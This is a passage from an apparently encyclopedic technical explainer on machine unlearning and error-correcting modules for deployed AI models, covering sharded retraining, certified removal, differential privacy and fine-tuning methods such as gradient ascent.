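# Machine unlearning and separate error-correcting modules for deployed AI models

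## Removing or correcting what a trained model has learned

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it behaves as if chosen data or knowledge had never been in its training, without retraining it from scratch. A corrector is a separate module that monitors the model in use, detects likely errors and blocks or replaces the output, leaving the model itself unchanged. Both exist because retraining a large model every time someone finds a fault would be too expensive.

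Individuals ask companies to erase or correct what a model outputs about them, as European data protection law in many cases entitles them to do. Copyright holders object to outputs that resemble their work, and safety researchers would prefer that some models had never learned, for example, the steps for making a toxic molecule. Models also make ordinary mistakes, which can lead to legal disputes. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), a statement by the European privacy organisation noyb, describes one such dispute. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure, and OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date, arguing that correction was not possible. OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing the man's name, but this would also block all other information about him. The case list on noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page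 still showed the complaint as pending more than two years after filing.

### Where the two ideas began

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. The paper focuses on the lineage of a piece of data, meaning the copies, statistics and models that a system derives from it. A member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The owner kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search record, because deleting it did not undo what the system had already inferred about him. Cao and Yang wanted systems that could also undo those inferences, to protect privacy, recover from attacks that put doctored samples into training data, and remove noise like the "Jeopardy!" search.

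Cao and Yang's unlearning method suits learning algorithms that use the training data only through a small number of sums. For example, a simple spam filter may store little more than counts of how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. To remove a message's influence, the operator subtracts its words from the counts and recomputes the filter. Cao and Yang report that removing one doctored sample from Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took over a day by retraining and less than a second with their method.

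Machine unlearning was studied before it had that name. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to work by Cauwenberghs and Poggio, more than two decades earlier, on "decremental learning" for support vector machines, a classical type of classifier. The paper also counts 810 preprints on the subject up to early December 2024, 428 of them from that year.

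Correctors came from a different group, mathematicians at the University of Leicester working with engineers from industry. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, considered the case where someone running a finished AI system lacks the computing power, time or original data to retrain it. They proposed adding a small device that singles out the cases the system gets wrong, and tried it on a neural network that detects pedestrians in images. Two years later, Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin (2018), in *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that such a device must be simple, leave the system's existing skills intact, learn quickly without repeated passes over the data, and take on new corrections without undoing old ones. Such a simple device can work because of a property of spaces with many dimensions.

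### How a network holds what it learned

Suppose someone asks a language model where Ruth Amsel, an invented private person, was born. She was born in Oslo, but the model answers "Lisbon" because an old local news page in its training data gave the wrong birthplace.

The model turns the question into numbers and multiplies and adds them through a series of layers. The last layer assigns an output probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The multipliers are called weights. GPT-2 Small, an old and fairly small language model that researchers still use for experiments, has 124 million parameters, nearly all of them weights. After "Ruth Amsel was born in the city of", the output probability might be 0.6 for "Lisbon" and 0.01 for "Oslo".

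Training sets the weights by means of a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts badly. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next in the text. When the next word on the news page is "Lisbon", a probability of 0.6 costs the model about 0.5, and a probability of 0.01 would have cost it 4.6. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, each recording how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A basic training step moves every weight a little way against its entry:

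$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $x$ for the training example, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size.

Because of this update rule, the news page is not stored in any single place in the weights. The page changes nearly all of them by tiny amounts, and every other page changes the same weights. Even an engineer who had logged these changes could not simply subtract the page's share. Each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, so the page also altered every later step. Subtraction works for the spam filter because each example's contribution to the counts does not depend on the examples before it. Bogen and colleagues write that an engineer can find and delete an example in a training dataset, because a dataset works like a database, but cannot do the same in a model's parameters.

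A fact can be readable from a network's internal activity even when it has no specific location in the weights. While processing a question, each layer produces a hidden state, the list of numbers it passes to the next layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each candidate answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) uses linear probes on invented people, each with one of 12 birth cities, and tests each person only with probes that were not trained on any prompt about that person. Blind guessing would be right about 8% of the time. If a probe does much better, the birthplace can be read from the hidden state, whatever the model outputs.

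### The model that never saw the data

Judging whether a model is "as if the data had never been there" requires a standard of comparison. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets it out formally. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data and $\mathcal{A}$ the training algorithm, which produces the weights $\theta = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$. A removal request specifies a forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$, the examples whose influence must be removed. The remaining examples form the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r = \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_f$, whose influence must stay. An unlearning procedure takes the trained weights and the forget set, often with some of the retained data, and returns new weights $\theta_u$. The standard of comparison is the never-taught model, whose weights $\theta_{-f} = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r)$ come from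 the same training without the forget set.

Training involves chance, typically in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. An unlearning procedure therefore can't be expected to reproduce one particular $\theta_{-f}$. Exact unlearning instead means that $\theta_u$ and $\theta_{-f}$ have the same probability distribution. Matching answers on a finite list of questions is not enough. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close, with or without a proof of how close.

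A model can still answer questions about people it was never taught about. Kaleem trained some copies of a model on 108 invented people and others on only 60 of them, then asked the second group about the 48 they had never met. Those copies still picked cities, but they picked the right one only 2 to 6% of the time, which is no better than chance. If unlearning should produce a model that behaves as if it had never been taught the facts, a model that has properly unlearned Ruth Amsel's page may still name some city when asked. A model that gives "Lisbon" a conspicuously low probability also fails this standard, because a never-taught model would not rate it so low.

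For the largest models, comparison with a retrained model is mostly hypothetical. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that full retraining is generally infeasible and that outsiders cannot access the proprietary data. The survey therefore adopts a looser goal, that the model should no longer have the forget set memorised and should keep everything else. This is easier to test, but it leaves open how the model should answer when asked about what it has forgotten.

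### What a request can be aimed at

The notation fits best when the goal is to remove the influence of particular records. Ruth Amsel can point to the news page, so that page is $\mathcal{D}_f$, and the model trained without it is well defined even if nobody can afford to build it.

Often the target is a fact or a whole body of knowledge, and nobody knows which records the model learned it from. Amsel may care less about the page than about stopping the model from saying she was born in Lisbon. The model may have learned this from a dozen copies of the page, or inferred it from texts that never state her birthplace. Xu and colleagues warn that a forget set (the records chosen for removal) can leave out records that contributed if it is chosen for convenience. According to Qiu and colleagues, the usual workaround is to assemble texts about the person or subject and use those as the forget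 set. The method then still depends on choosing the right records, and it inherits any gaps in the assembled texts.

Even a complete forget set might not be enough, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues describe a company that removes a person's records by retraining its model from scratch. A user then gives the retrained model the person's address and demographic details, and the model's output reveals the person's health status, based on what it learned from similar people. Similarly, a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman it finds and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would also lose a lot that nobody had complained about. Somebody has to decide where the forget set ends, and how meaningful the never-taught model is depends on that decision.

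A request may also target a behaviour or capability, such as rudeness or the use of a particular software tool. A list of texts describes such a target poorly, because the same behaviour can appear in many different sentences. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) applied several standard unlearning methods to a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, with an impolite persona. The model could reproduce less of its old answers and still be rude. In two trials, the output collapsed so badly that only 19 and 3 of 250 responses yielded a valid verdict, although both trials had at first looked like successes. A test of remembered wording would have been misleading both when the model stayed rude and when its output collapsed.

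### Five things to do about one wrong answer

Suppose the company accepts that its model is wrong about Ruth Amsel. The least it can do is delete the source record, the news page in its training dataset. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model will still answer "Lisbon". The deletion can correct the answer only after the next full training run, and only if no other page repeats the error. Some errors may have no source page. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway about a man whom ChatGPT had described as the convicted murderer of two of his children, with some true details of his life mixed in. Jansen and Meyerdierks use the case in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) to explain that a false statement of this sort is newly generated text. It does not reproduce an error in the training data, so there is no record to delete.

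Unlearning changes the model's weights. If it works, the model answers questions about Amsel as the never-taught model would, with no training data about her, or none about where she comes from. Unlearning does not teach the model that she comes from Oslo, and the model may still infer Lisbon if the retained data places her parents there. The news page stays in the dataset unless somebody also deletes it, so removing the claim from both the model and the dataset takes both operations. Bogen and colleagues add that removing one set of facts can change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated facts, and that nobody can reliably predict which ones.

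Suppression stops the model from giving an answer but leaves the knowledge in its weights. The company can filter the user's question or the model's reply, or it can train the model further until it declines to answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey that treats suppression as a separate family of methods, identifies the input, the hidden state and the output scores as possible points of intervention. To catch statements about Ruth Amsel's birthplace, a filter must recognise them, so the system as a whole still holds her name and some description of what to block.

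The distinction between unlearning and suppression causes more confusion than any other in this field. Bogen and colleagues observe that most methods called unlearning in generative AI target the model's outputs. An operator can try to remove knowledge and only hide it, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) presents this as generally true of existing methods. Whether a method has unlearned or suppressed something depends on whether the knowledge is still in the model afterwards, not on the method's name or the intention behind it.

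Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model answers "Oslo". According to Qiu and colleagues, editing differs from unlearning in its goal, because an editor knows the new answer beforehand, while unlearning need not replace the old answer with anything. Editing is the natural repair for a company that wants accurate answers, but whether it suits Amsel depends on what she asked for. If she wanted the model to hold nothing about her, the edit has made matters worse, since the model now gives out her real birthplace. Traces of the old association may also survive, and Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for those traces.

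The company can also leave the model's weights unchanged and attach a corrector. The corrector reads the question, the model's hidden state, its output, or some combination of these. When it detects the pattern of the known error, it substitutes "Oslo" or withholds the reply. In the scheme of Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin, the model and its first corrector count as a new system, to which an engineer can attach a second corrector when the next mistake turns up, and so on in a cascade. The model still contains the old answer, so anyone who obtains the weights without the corrector will get "Lisbon".

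A corrector that only blocks is hard to tell from a filter and has the same weakness as a method of erasure. However, it needs neither the training data nor a change to the weights, an operator can remove it, and it can do harm only when it intervenes. It should be judged by how many errors it catches, including ones slightly different from those it was built on, and by how many good answers it spoils. A model that was never taught the material is the wrong standard for it, because people don't attach correctors to make a model ignorant.

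## Deleting training data with exact or proven guarantees

Retraining from scratch without the forget set always achieves exact unlearning, and its only drawback is the amount of computation it takes. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed reducing that computation by preparing for deletions before training starts. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), confines each record's influence to a small part of the system, so a deletion requires retraining only that part.

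### Training in shards

The operator shuffles the training data, splits it into shards and trains one model on each. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can affect only the model for its own shard. The operator also divides each shard into slices and trains that shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each new slice. To classify an input, the operator runs every model on it and chooses the label with the most votes.

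Suppose Ruth Amsel's news page lies in slice 30 of 50, in the seventh of 20 shards. The operator deletes the page, loads the seventh model's checkpoint from just before slice 30, and repeats training stages 30 to 50. The other nineteen models never saw the page, so the unlearning is exact, provided the voting rule doesn't learn from the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a controller that would learn how much weight to give each model, but it improved accuracy only modestly and would have needed retraining after some deletions.

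Slicing speeds up the average deletion by at most 1.5 times, however many checkpoints the operator stores. Each stage trains on all the earlier slices as well as the new one, so the late stages are the longest, and nearly every deletion requires repeating them. With $R$ slices, the average deletion repeats a fraction $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$ of the shard's training. Slicing also requires a learning method that can continue from a saved state, which rules out decision trees.

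Sharding saves far more, as long as deletions are few. With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on one twentieth of the data. When $K$ deletions arrive together and fall at random among $S$ shards, a given shard escapes all of them with probability $(1 - 1/S)^K$, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right].$$

For 20 shards this gives:

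| Deletions in one batch | Shards to retrain | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 6.7 | 34% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Handling the 20 deletions one at a time would mean 20 shard retrainings, which take as much computation as retraining the full model. Batching saves about a third of that computation, but the data stay in the model while the operator waits for more requests. Even a single request to remove the news page would mean retraining about nine of the 20 shards if a dozen copies were scattered among them at random.

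Bourtoule and colleagues estimated that sharding saves almost no retraining beyond about three deletion requests per shard. They expected real demand to stay below this, because Google's figures on the right to be forgotten suggested roughly one request per million records. However, the saving depends on the absolute number of requests. At the same rate, a dataset of ten billion documents would draw 10,000 requests. Unless these arrived slowly, they would affect every shard in any system with a practical number of shards.

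Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less of it. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two percentage points on a set of shopping records and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Unlearning was 4.63 times faster than retraining for 8 requests on the shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on SVHN. The results were much worse on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Unlearning was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. This is largely because each ImageNet shard had only 64 examples of each class, compared with about 3,000 for SVHN.

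Two techniques can recover some of the lost accuracy. Averaging the models' output probabilities, instead of counting votes, recovered 4.37 points of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. In a test with 10 shards on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, starting every shard's model from one already trained on public images cut the loss of ordinary accuracy to about 4 points. The loss can be negligible on easy tasks. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) reports a loss of less than 0.7 points on each of three image datasets.

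An operator who can predict which people will ask for deletion can group those people's records in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with customers in three countries, one of which had customers much more likely to request deletion. Grouping reduced the retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that grouping could also make predictions less fair, since people whom a model treats badly may be the most likely to request deletion.

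*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the exact guarantee holds only when deletion requests do not depend on the published models. If people ask for deletion because the published system reproduces their data, who asks depends partly on how the data was randomly split into shards. The remaining records then carry some information about that split, which they would not do after retraining from scratch with a new random split. The paper proves a deletion guarantee that covers such requests for a variant that draws the shards independently of one another.

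For language models, the main obstacle is the number of models. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that an operator must train and store one model per shard and run all of them for each answer, and that the combined answers get worse as the number of shards grows. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that the approach is rarely practical at this scale. A less resource-intensive variant keeps one large frozen model and shards only the data for its adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of it. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes several systems of this kind. Their guarantee covers only the data used to train the adapters. If Amsel's page was in the large model's original training data, retraining an adapter does not remove the page's influence on the large model.

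### Subtracting one record's influence

Sharding has to be set up before training. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) instead adjust the model after training. They calculate how much a record changed the weights and reverse that change.

For example, a model might have a single weight $w$ and learn from the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, with the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$ for each number $x$. Training settles on the mean, $w = 10$. The gradient for each number is $w - x$, so the five gradients at that point are 8, 6, 4, 2 and −20. They add up to zero, which is why training stops there.

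Removing 30 takes away the −20 and leaves a slope of 20. Each of the four remaining numbers contributes a curvature of 1, meaning that its gradient changes by 1 for every unit that $w$ moves. The total slope therefore falls by 4 with each unit that $w$ moves down, and reaches zero after five units:

$$10 + \frac{10 - 30}{4} = 5.$$

The mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is also 5, so one step gives exactly the retrained answer. With many weights the rule is the same:

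$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

$w^*$ stands for the trained weights and $\Delta$ for the gradient that the removed record contributed. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss on the retained data. This update is called a Newton step.

It was exact because a squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Most losses do not. Take a spam filter with one weight, which gives every message the same probability of being spam, $1/(1 + e^{-w})$. Three of its five training messages are spam, so it learns a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to $w = 0.405$. After the removal of one spam message, two of the four remaining messages are spam, and retraining would give a probability of 0.5, or $w = 0$. In the Newton step, the removed message contributed a gradient of $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, and each remaining message has a curvature of $0.6 \times 0.4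 = 0.24$:

$$0.405 - \frac{0.4}{4 \times 0.24} = -0.011.$$

The step overshoots slightly because the curvature per message rises from 0.24 to 0.25 on the way. A second Newton step would leave an error of less than a millionth. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that a second step also helps in logistic regression, the standard model of this type, with $p$ weights and a similar number of records. As $p$ grows, the error shrinks in proportion to $p^{-0.5}$ after one step and to $p^{-1.5}$ after two.

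### What a certificate promises

Even a small distance from the retrained weights, such as an error of 0.011, can reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight depends on a single record. Without that record, training leaves the weight at exactly zero. If the removal procedure leaves it at 0.001, anyone who can read the weights can tell that the model was trained on the record.

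Their definition therefore compares probabilities. Let $\theta_u$ be the model after the removal and $\theta_{-f}$ the never-taught model. A procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified removal if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$P(\theta_u \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\theta_{-f} \in T) + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. Exact unlearning is the case $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$. The number $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the main bound fails, and Guo and colleagues set it to 0.0001. To get a sense of $\varepsilon$, imagine an observer who thinks it equally likely that the operator removed the record and that it was never there. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, studying the weights can make the observer at most 73% sure of either. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is about 52%.

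$T$ can be any set, including the set of all models that answer "Lisbon", so the guarantee limits differences in behaviour as well as in weights.

To meet the definition, Guo and colleagues hide the leftover error under noise added during the original training. They add a random linear term to the loss, so that training ends at a random point near the true minimum. In the spam example, someone with the four remaining messages could calculate that the loss still has a slope of −0.011 at the final weight, which a filter that was actually retrained would not have. If the random term typically contributes a much larger slope, the observer can infer very little from this discrepancy.

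The amount of noise determines how large the sum of the leftover slopes may be. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the limit is a little less than a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. The operator keeps a running total of upper bounds on the slopes, and retrains from scratch with fresh noise when the total exceeds the limit. Deleting unusual records adds more to the total. In a test with handwritten digits, misshapen 3s and 8s needed the largest corrections, presumably because the model had to memorise them individually.

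Adding more noise allows more removals before retraining but lowers accuracy. On a million photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues supported more than 10,000 removals by accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. However, the certificate covered only a linear classifier, which used features extracted from the photographs by a large network trained on other, public images. The experiment did not include removing any of that network's training data.

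### Why the proofs needed convex losses

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl. With regularisation, a penalty on large weights, it has exactly one lowest point and curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The proof by Guo and colleagues depends on both properties. The single lowest point means that retraining has only one possible result for any given draw of the noise, which gives the Newton step a definite target. The minimum curvature limits the length of the step. For logistic regression with $n$ records and regularisation strength $\lambda$, the leftover slope after one removal is at most $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$.

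The loss of a deep network has many valleys, ridges and nearly flat stretches. If each step is the slope divided by the curvature, a slope of 1 and a curvature of 0.0001 produce a step of 10,000. Where the curvature is negative, the step leads towards a ridge. Retraining may also end in a different valley, too far from the old weights for a short step to reach. Influence methods, which estimate a record's effect from slopes and curvatures at the trained weights, have the same problem. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, write that the local linearity these methods assume does not strictly hold in deep models.

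*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, large enough to outweigh the most negative value. The loss near the trained weights is then bowl-shaped, and the step has a bounded length. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), this method requires the operator to know the smallest curvature at the optimal model. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) instead replaces the network with a linear approximation, which makes the problem convex. It is for operators who no longer have the original data and must use a similar dataset in its place.

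The Hessian's size is a separate problem, because it has one entry for every pair of weights. For GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, that is about 15 million billion entries, or some 60 petabytes at four bytes each. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) avoids storing the Hessian by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates the Newton step by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Its guarantees for long sequences of deletions still assume a strongly convex loss. Influence-based unlearning is also not always faster than retraining. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, it was 1.5 to 6.5 times faster on two image datasets and slower on a third.

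*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) shows that, in the convex setting, the number of passes over the retained data depends mainly on the share of data removed and the strength of regularisation. A stricter $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ adds few passes. Large deletions require more computation and may also invalidate the certificate. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that the Newton approximation can fail when the forget set is not a random sample of the data. Real deletion requests are rarely random samples, since they tend to concern one person, publisher or subject.

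### Certified unlearning for neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues dropped the assumption of convexity altogether. Their procedure, noisy fine-tuning, first scales the trained weights down if their overall length exceeds a limit. It then trains the model further on the retained data only, with three changes to the ordinary training step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\mathrm{clip}(g) + \lambda\theta\right) + \xi.$$

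Clipping shortens the gradient $g$ whenever it is longer than a fixed limit. The term $\lambda\theta$ pulls all weights towards zero, and $\xi$ adds fresh random noise to every weight.

Comparing two runs of the procedure, one from the original model and one from a model trained without the forget set, shows why this removes information. The first scaling limits how far apart the two models can start. Clipping limits how much further apart each step can move them, whatever the shape of the loss, and the pull towards zero brings them closer together. Noise then masks the remaining difference, so the two runs can be told apart only within the limits set by the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Afterwards, the operator can fine-tune on the retained data without noise to recover accuracy, because this adds no information about the forget set.

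This version of the definition compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. A procedure that replaced every model with random numbers would therefore satisfy it. Dolgova and Stich (2026) point out in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the definition certifies indistinguishability but not model quality.

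The first experiments, by Koloskova and colleagues, used networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, and removed a random 10% of the data. In one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight. Over 20,000 weights, this adds a random vector about 35 units long at every step, although the initial scaling had limited the vector of all the weights to a length of 20. After 30 such steps, accuracy was close to zero.

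The network did retain something useful, since it then learned faster than a new one. It reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes over the data and 50% after 23 or 24, while retraining from scratch took 18 and 30 passes. These accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, and the advantage shrank as the target accuracy rose.

The savings were also small in a more realistic test. Koloskova and colleagues froze ResNet-18, a standard image network trained on public pictures, and certified the removal of data from a small three-layer network on top of it. On CIFAR-100, their method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, while retraining took 34.

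Noise does more damage as networks grow because the length of the noise vector rises with the square root of the number of weights. At 0.25 per weight, the noise vector for GPT-2 Small would be about 2,800 units long. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) reports that even slight random changes to the first layer of five pretrained models noticeably reduced their accuracy.

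To limit how much each step disturbs the network, Dolgova and Stich divide the weights into 2 to 10 blocks and add noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. When they removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes this way, accuracy ended at 83.37%, compared with 86.14% after retraining. Their method took 0.85 minutes, while retraining took 46.

That is by far the best of these results, but the certificate behind it is weaker. The original proof holds for any starting weights, and Dolgova and Stich show that a certificate of this kind cannot guarantee both good accuracy and much less computation than retraining. Suppose a fixed number of noisy steps turned the trained model into a good unlearned one. By the same proof, the same number of steps from random weights would give a nearly indistinguishable model, which would be almost as good. That would amount to retraining from scratch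 in the same number of steps as unlearning.

They therefore assume that the original model and the retrained one are within a certain distance of each other, and add only enough noise to cover that distance. They estimate the distance by training ten pairs of models, with and without data of the kind to be removed. If the estimate is too low, the stated $\varepsilon$ is too low as well, although the operator can recalculate $\varepsilon$ later without repeating the unlearning. Training ten pairs of models also takes far more compute than the single retraining the method is supposed to replace. The method therefore saves compute only if the operator expects many similar deletions and can reuse the estimate. A substantially different kind of deletion requires a new estimate.

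None of these experiments certified a removal from the weights of a large language model. Koloskova and colleagues name the number of parameters as an obstacle to scaling, and such a certificate is still far from achievable for a model with billions of them.

### The difference from differential privacy

The inequality in the definition of certified removal comes from differential privacy, a standard from the study of confidential databases. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, again with a small allowance $\delta$. Certified removal instead compares a model after the record's removal to one trained without the record.

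As Guo and colleagues observe, a differentially private model therefore already meets the definition of certified removal without any removal step, because no record influences it enough to need removing. The drawback is that the noise has to hide every record from the start, including those of people who never request deletion. In a test on the house numbers at $\varepsilon \approx 0.1$, a fully private network reached an accuracy of 22.7%. Guo and colleagues reached 71.2% by making only the feature-extracting layers private and using certified removal for a linear classifier on top.

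Accuracy falls further when a request covers more records, because a differential privacy guarantee for one record weakens in proportion to the size of the group it has to cover. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 for one record becomes 50 for 5,000 records. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Koloskova and colleagues, differentially private training never exceeded 20% accuracy in 50 passes, even with an $\varepsilon$ of 50 for the whole forget set. Noisy fine-tuning reached 60% with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.

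Certified removal does not protect the data of people who have not asked to be removed. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new input by copying the label of the closest one. Deleting a record removes its influence completely, but the classifier holds the full record until then. Someone worried about what a model might reveal today must either rely on differential privacy or request removal.

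Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of unlearning because it limits a record's influence without reducing it to zero. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero would prevent the model from learning anything. They raise a similar objection to the certificates of Guo and colleagues, which also allow a small remaining influence. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the person wants the data deleted. It would probably satisfy someone who fears exposure, since an observer can learn almost nothing from the remaining influence, but not someone who wants a company to stop profiting from their work.

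### Knowledge without a list of records

All these guarantees assume that someone has already specified the forget set. They also assume that the operator follows the procedure honestly, which an outsider may be unable to check. If a company lists only eleven of the twelve copies of Amsel's news page in the forget set, an exact procedure returns a model trained on the twelfth. That model may well keep answering "Lisbon", and the guarantee would still be valid.

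Even a complete list may not help, since a model can generalise from the remaining data. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that people should prefer a model that saw their data but has a certificate that it will not reveal private facts about them over one that never saw the data but may still reveal those facts. They propose using a proven limit on how often a model produces unwanted output instead of comparing the model with a retrained one.

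A valid $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ certificate guarantees that every behaviour is about as likely as in the model used for comparison, so they go too far when they write that even certified indistinguishability from a retrained model guarantees nothing about outputs. Their reason, that tiny changes in the weights can change behaviour a great deal, is a good objection to methods that only bring the weights close to the retrained ones. They are also right that a certificate cannot guarantee that the comparison model itself behaves well.

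Their preferred alternative, a statistical method called conformal prediction, measures a model's errors on a sample of inputs and derives a limit on its errors for future inputs of the same kind. That limit may not hold when people try to extract private or dangerous information, because they choose their inputs deliberately.

Some targets, such as false statements that appear in no training record, have no records to delete. Dangerous skills are difficult to delete because too many records contribute to them. A model's ability to plan the synthesis of a toxic molecule may draw on thousands of ordinary chemistry texts, and a model retrained without all of them would know little chemistry. Developers who want to remove such an ability usually use fine-tuning instead, which does not prove how much of the ability remains.

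## Fine-tuning a language model to forget

Fine-tuning means training a finished model briefly on a small set of texts. To make a model forget, engineers fine-tune it on the forget set with a loss that falls as the model gets worse at those texts. They usually add a second loss to preserve the model's other behavior. This method works on any model whose weights they have and requires no preparation before the original training. It is also quick. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 10 to 37 minutes per run for models with one to three billion weights.

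Without a formal guarantee that a fine-tuned model has forgotten the targeted data, researchers have to measure how closely it matches a model never trained on that data. Different scores can rank the same unlearning methods in different orders.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest method runs the training step backwards. *Unlearning in LLMs* credits a 2023 paper by Jang and colleagues with applying it to language models. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, and gradient ascent moves them along it:

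$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x;\theta).$$

Papers usually write this as a loss to minimise. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, the loss is the average log probability of the answers in the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

On Ruth Amsel's news page, each step makes "Lisbon" less probable after "Ruth Amsel was born in the city of".

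Ascent starts from the final weights, not from the weights the model had when it was first trained on the page, so it does not retrace the path of training. It also has no natural stopping point. A language model's last layer computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the next token in the text has probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its score has size $1-p$. This gradient shrinks during ordinary training as $p$ approaches 1, but grows during ascent as $p$ falls. Its size is 0.4 when "Lisbon" has a probability of 0.6, rises to 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 0.01, and stays near 1 from then on. By that point the model has stopped answering "Lisbon", but every further step still changes weights that its other answers depend on.

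Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called the result catastrophic collapse. They proved that when ascent is applied to logistic regression, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, an open language model, on profiles of 200 invented authors and used ascent to try to make it forget two of them. The model came closest to matching a model never taught about those two at the sixth step, after which the match worsened drastically. With more steps, the model produces gibberish. An engineer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best stopping point.

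### Gradient difference

The usual remedy is a retain term. Gradient difference combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

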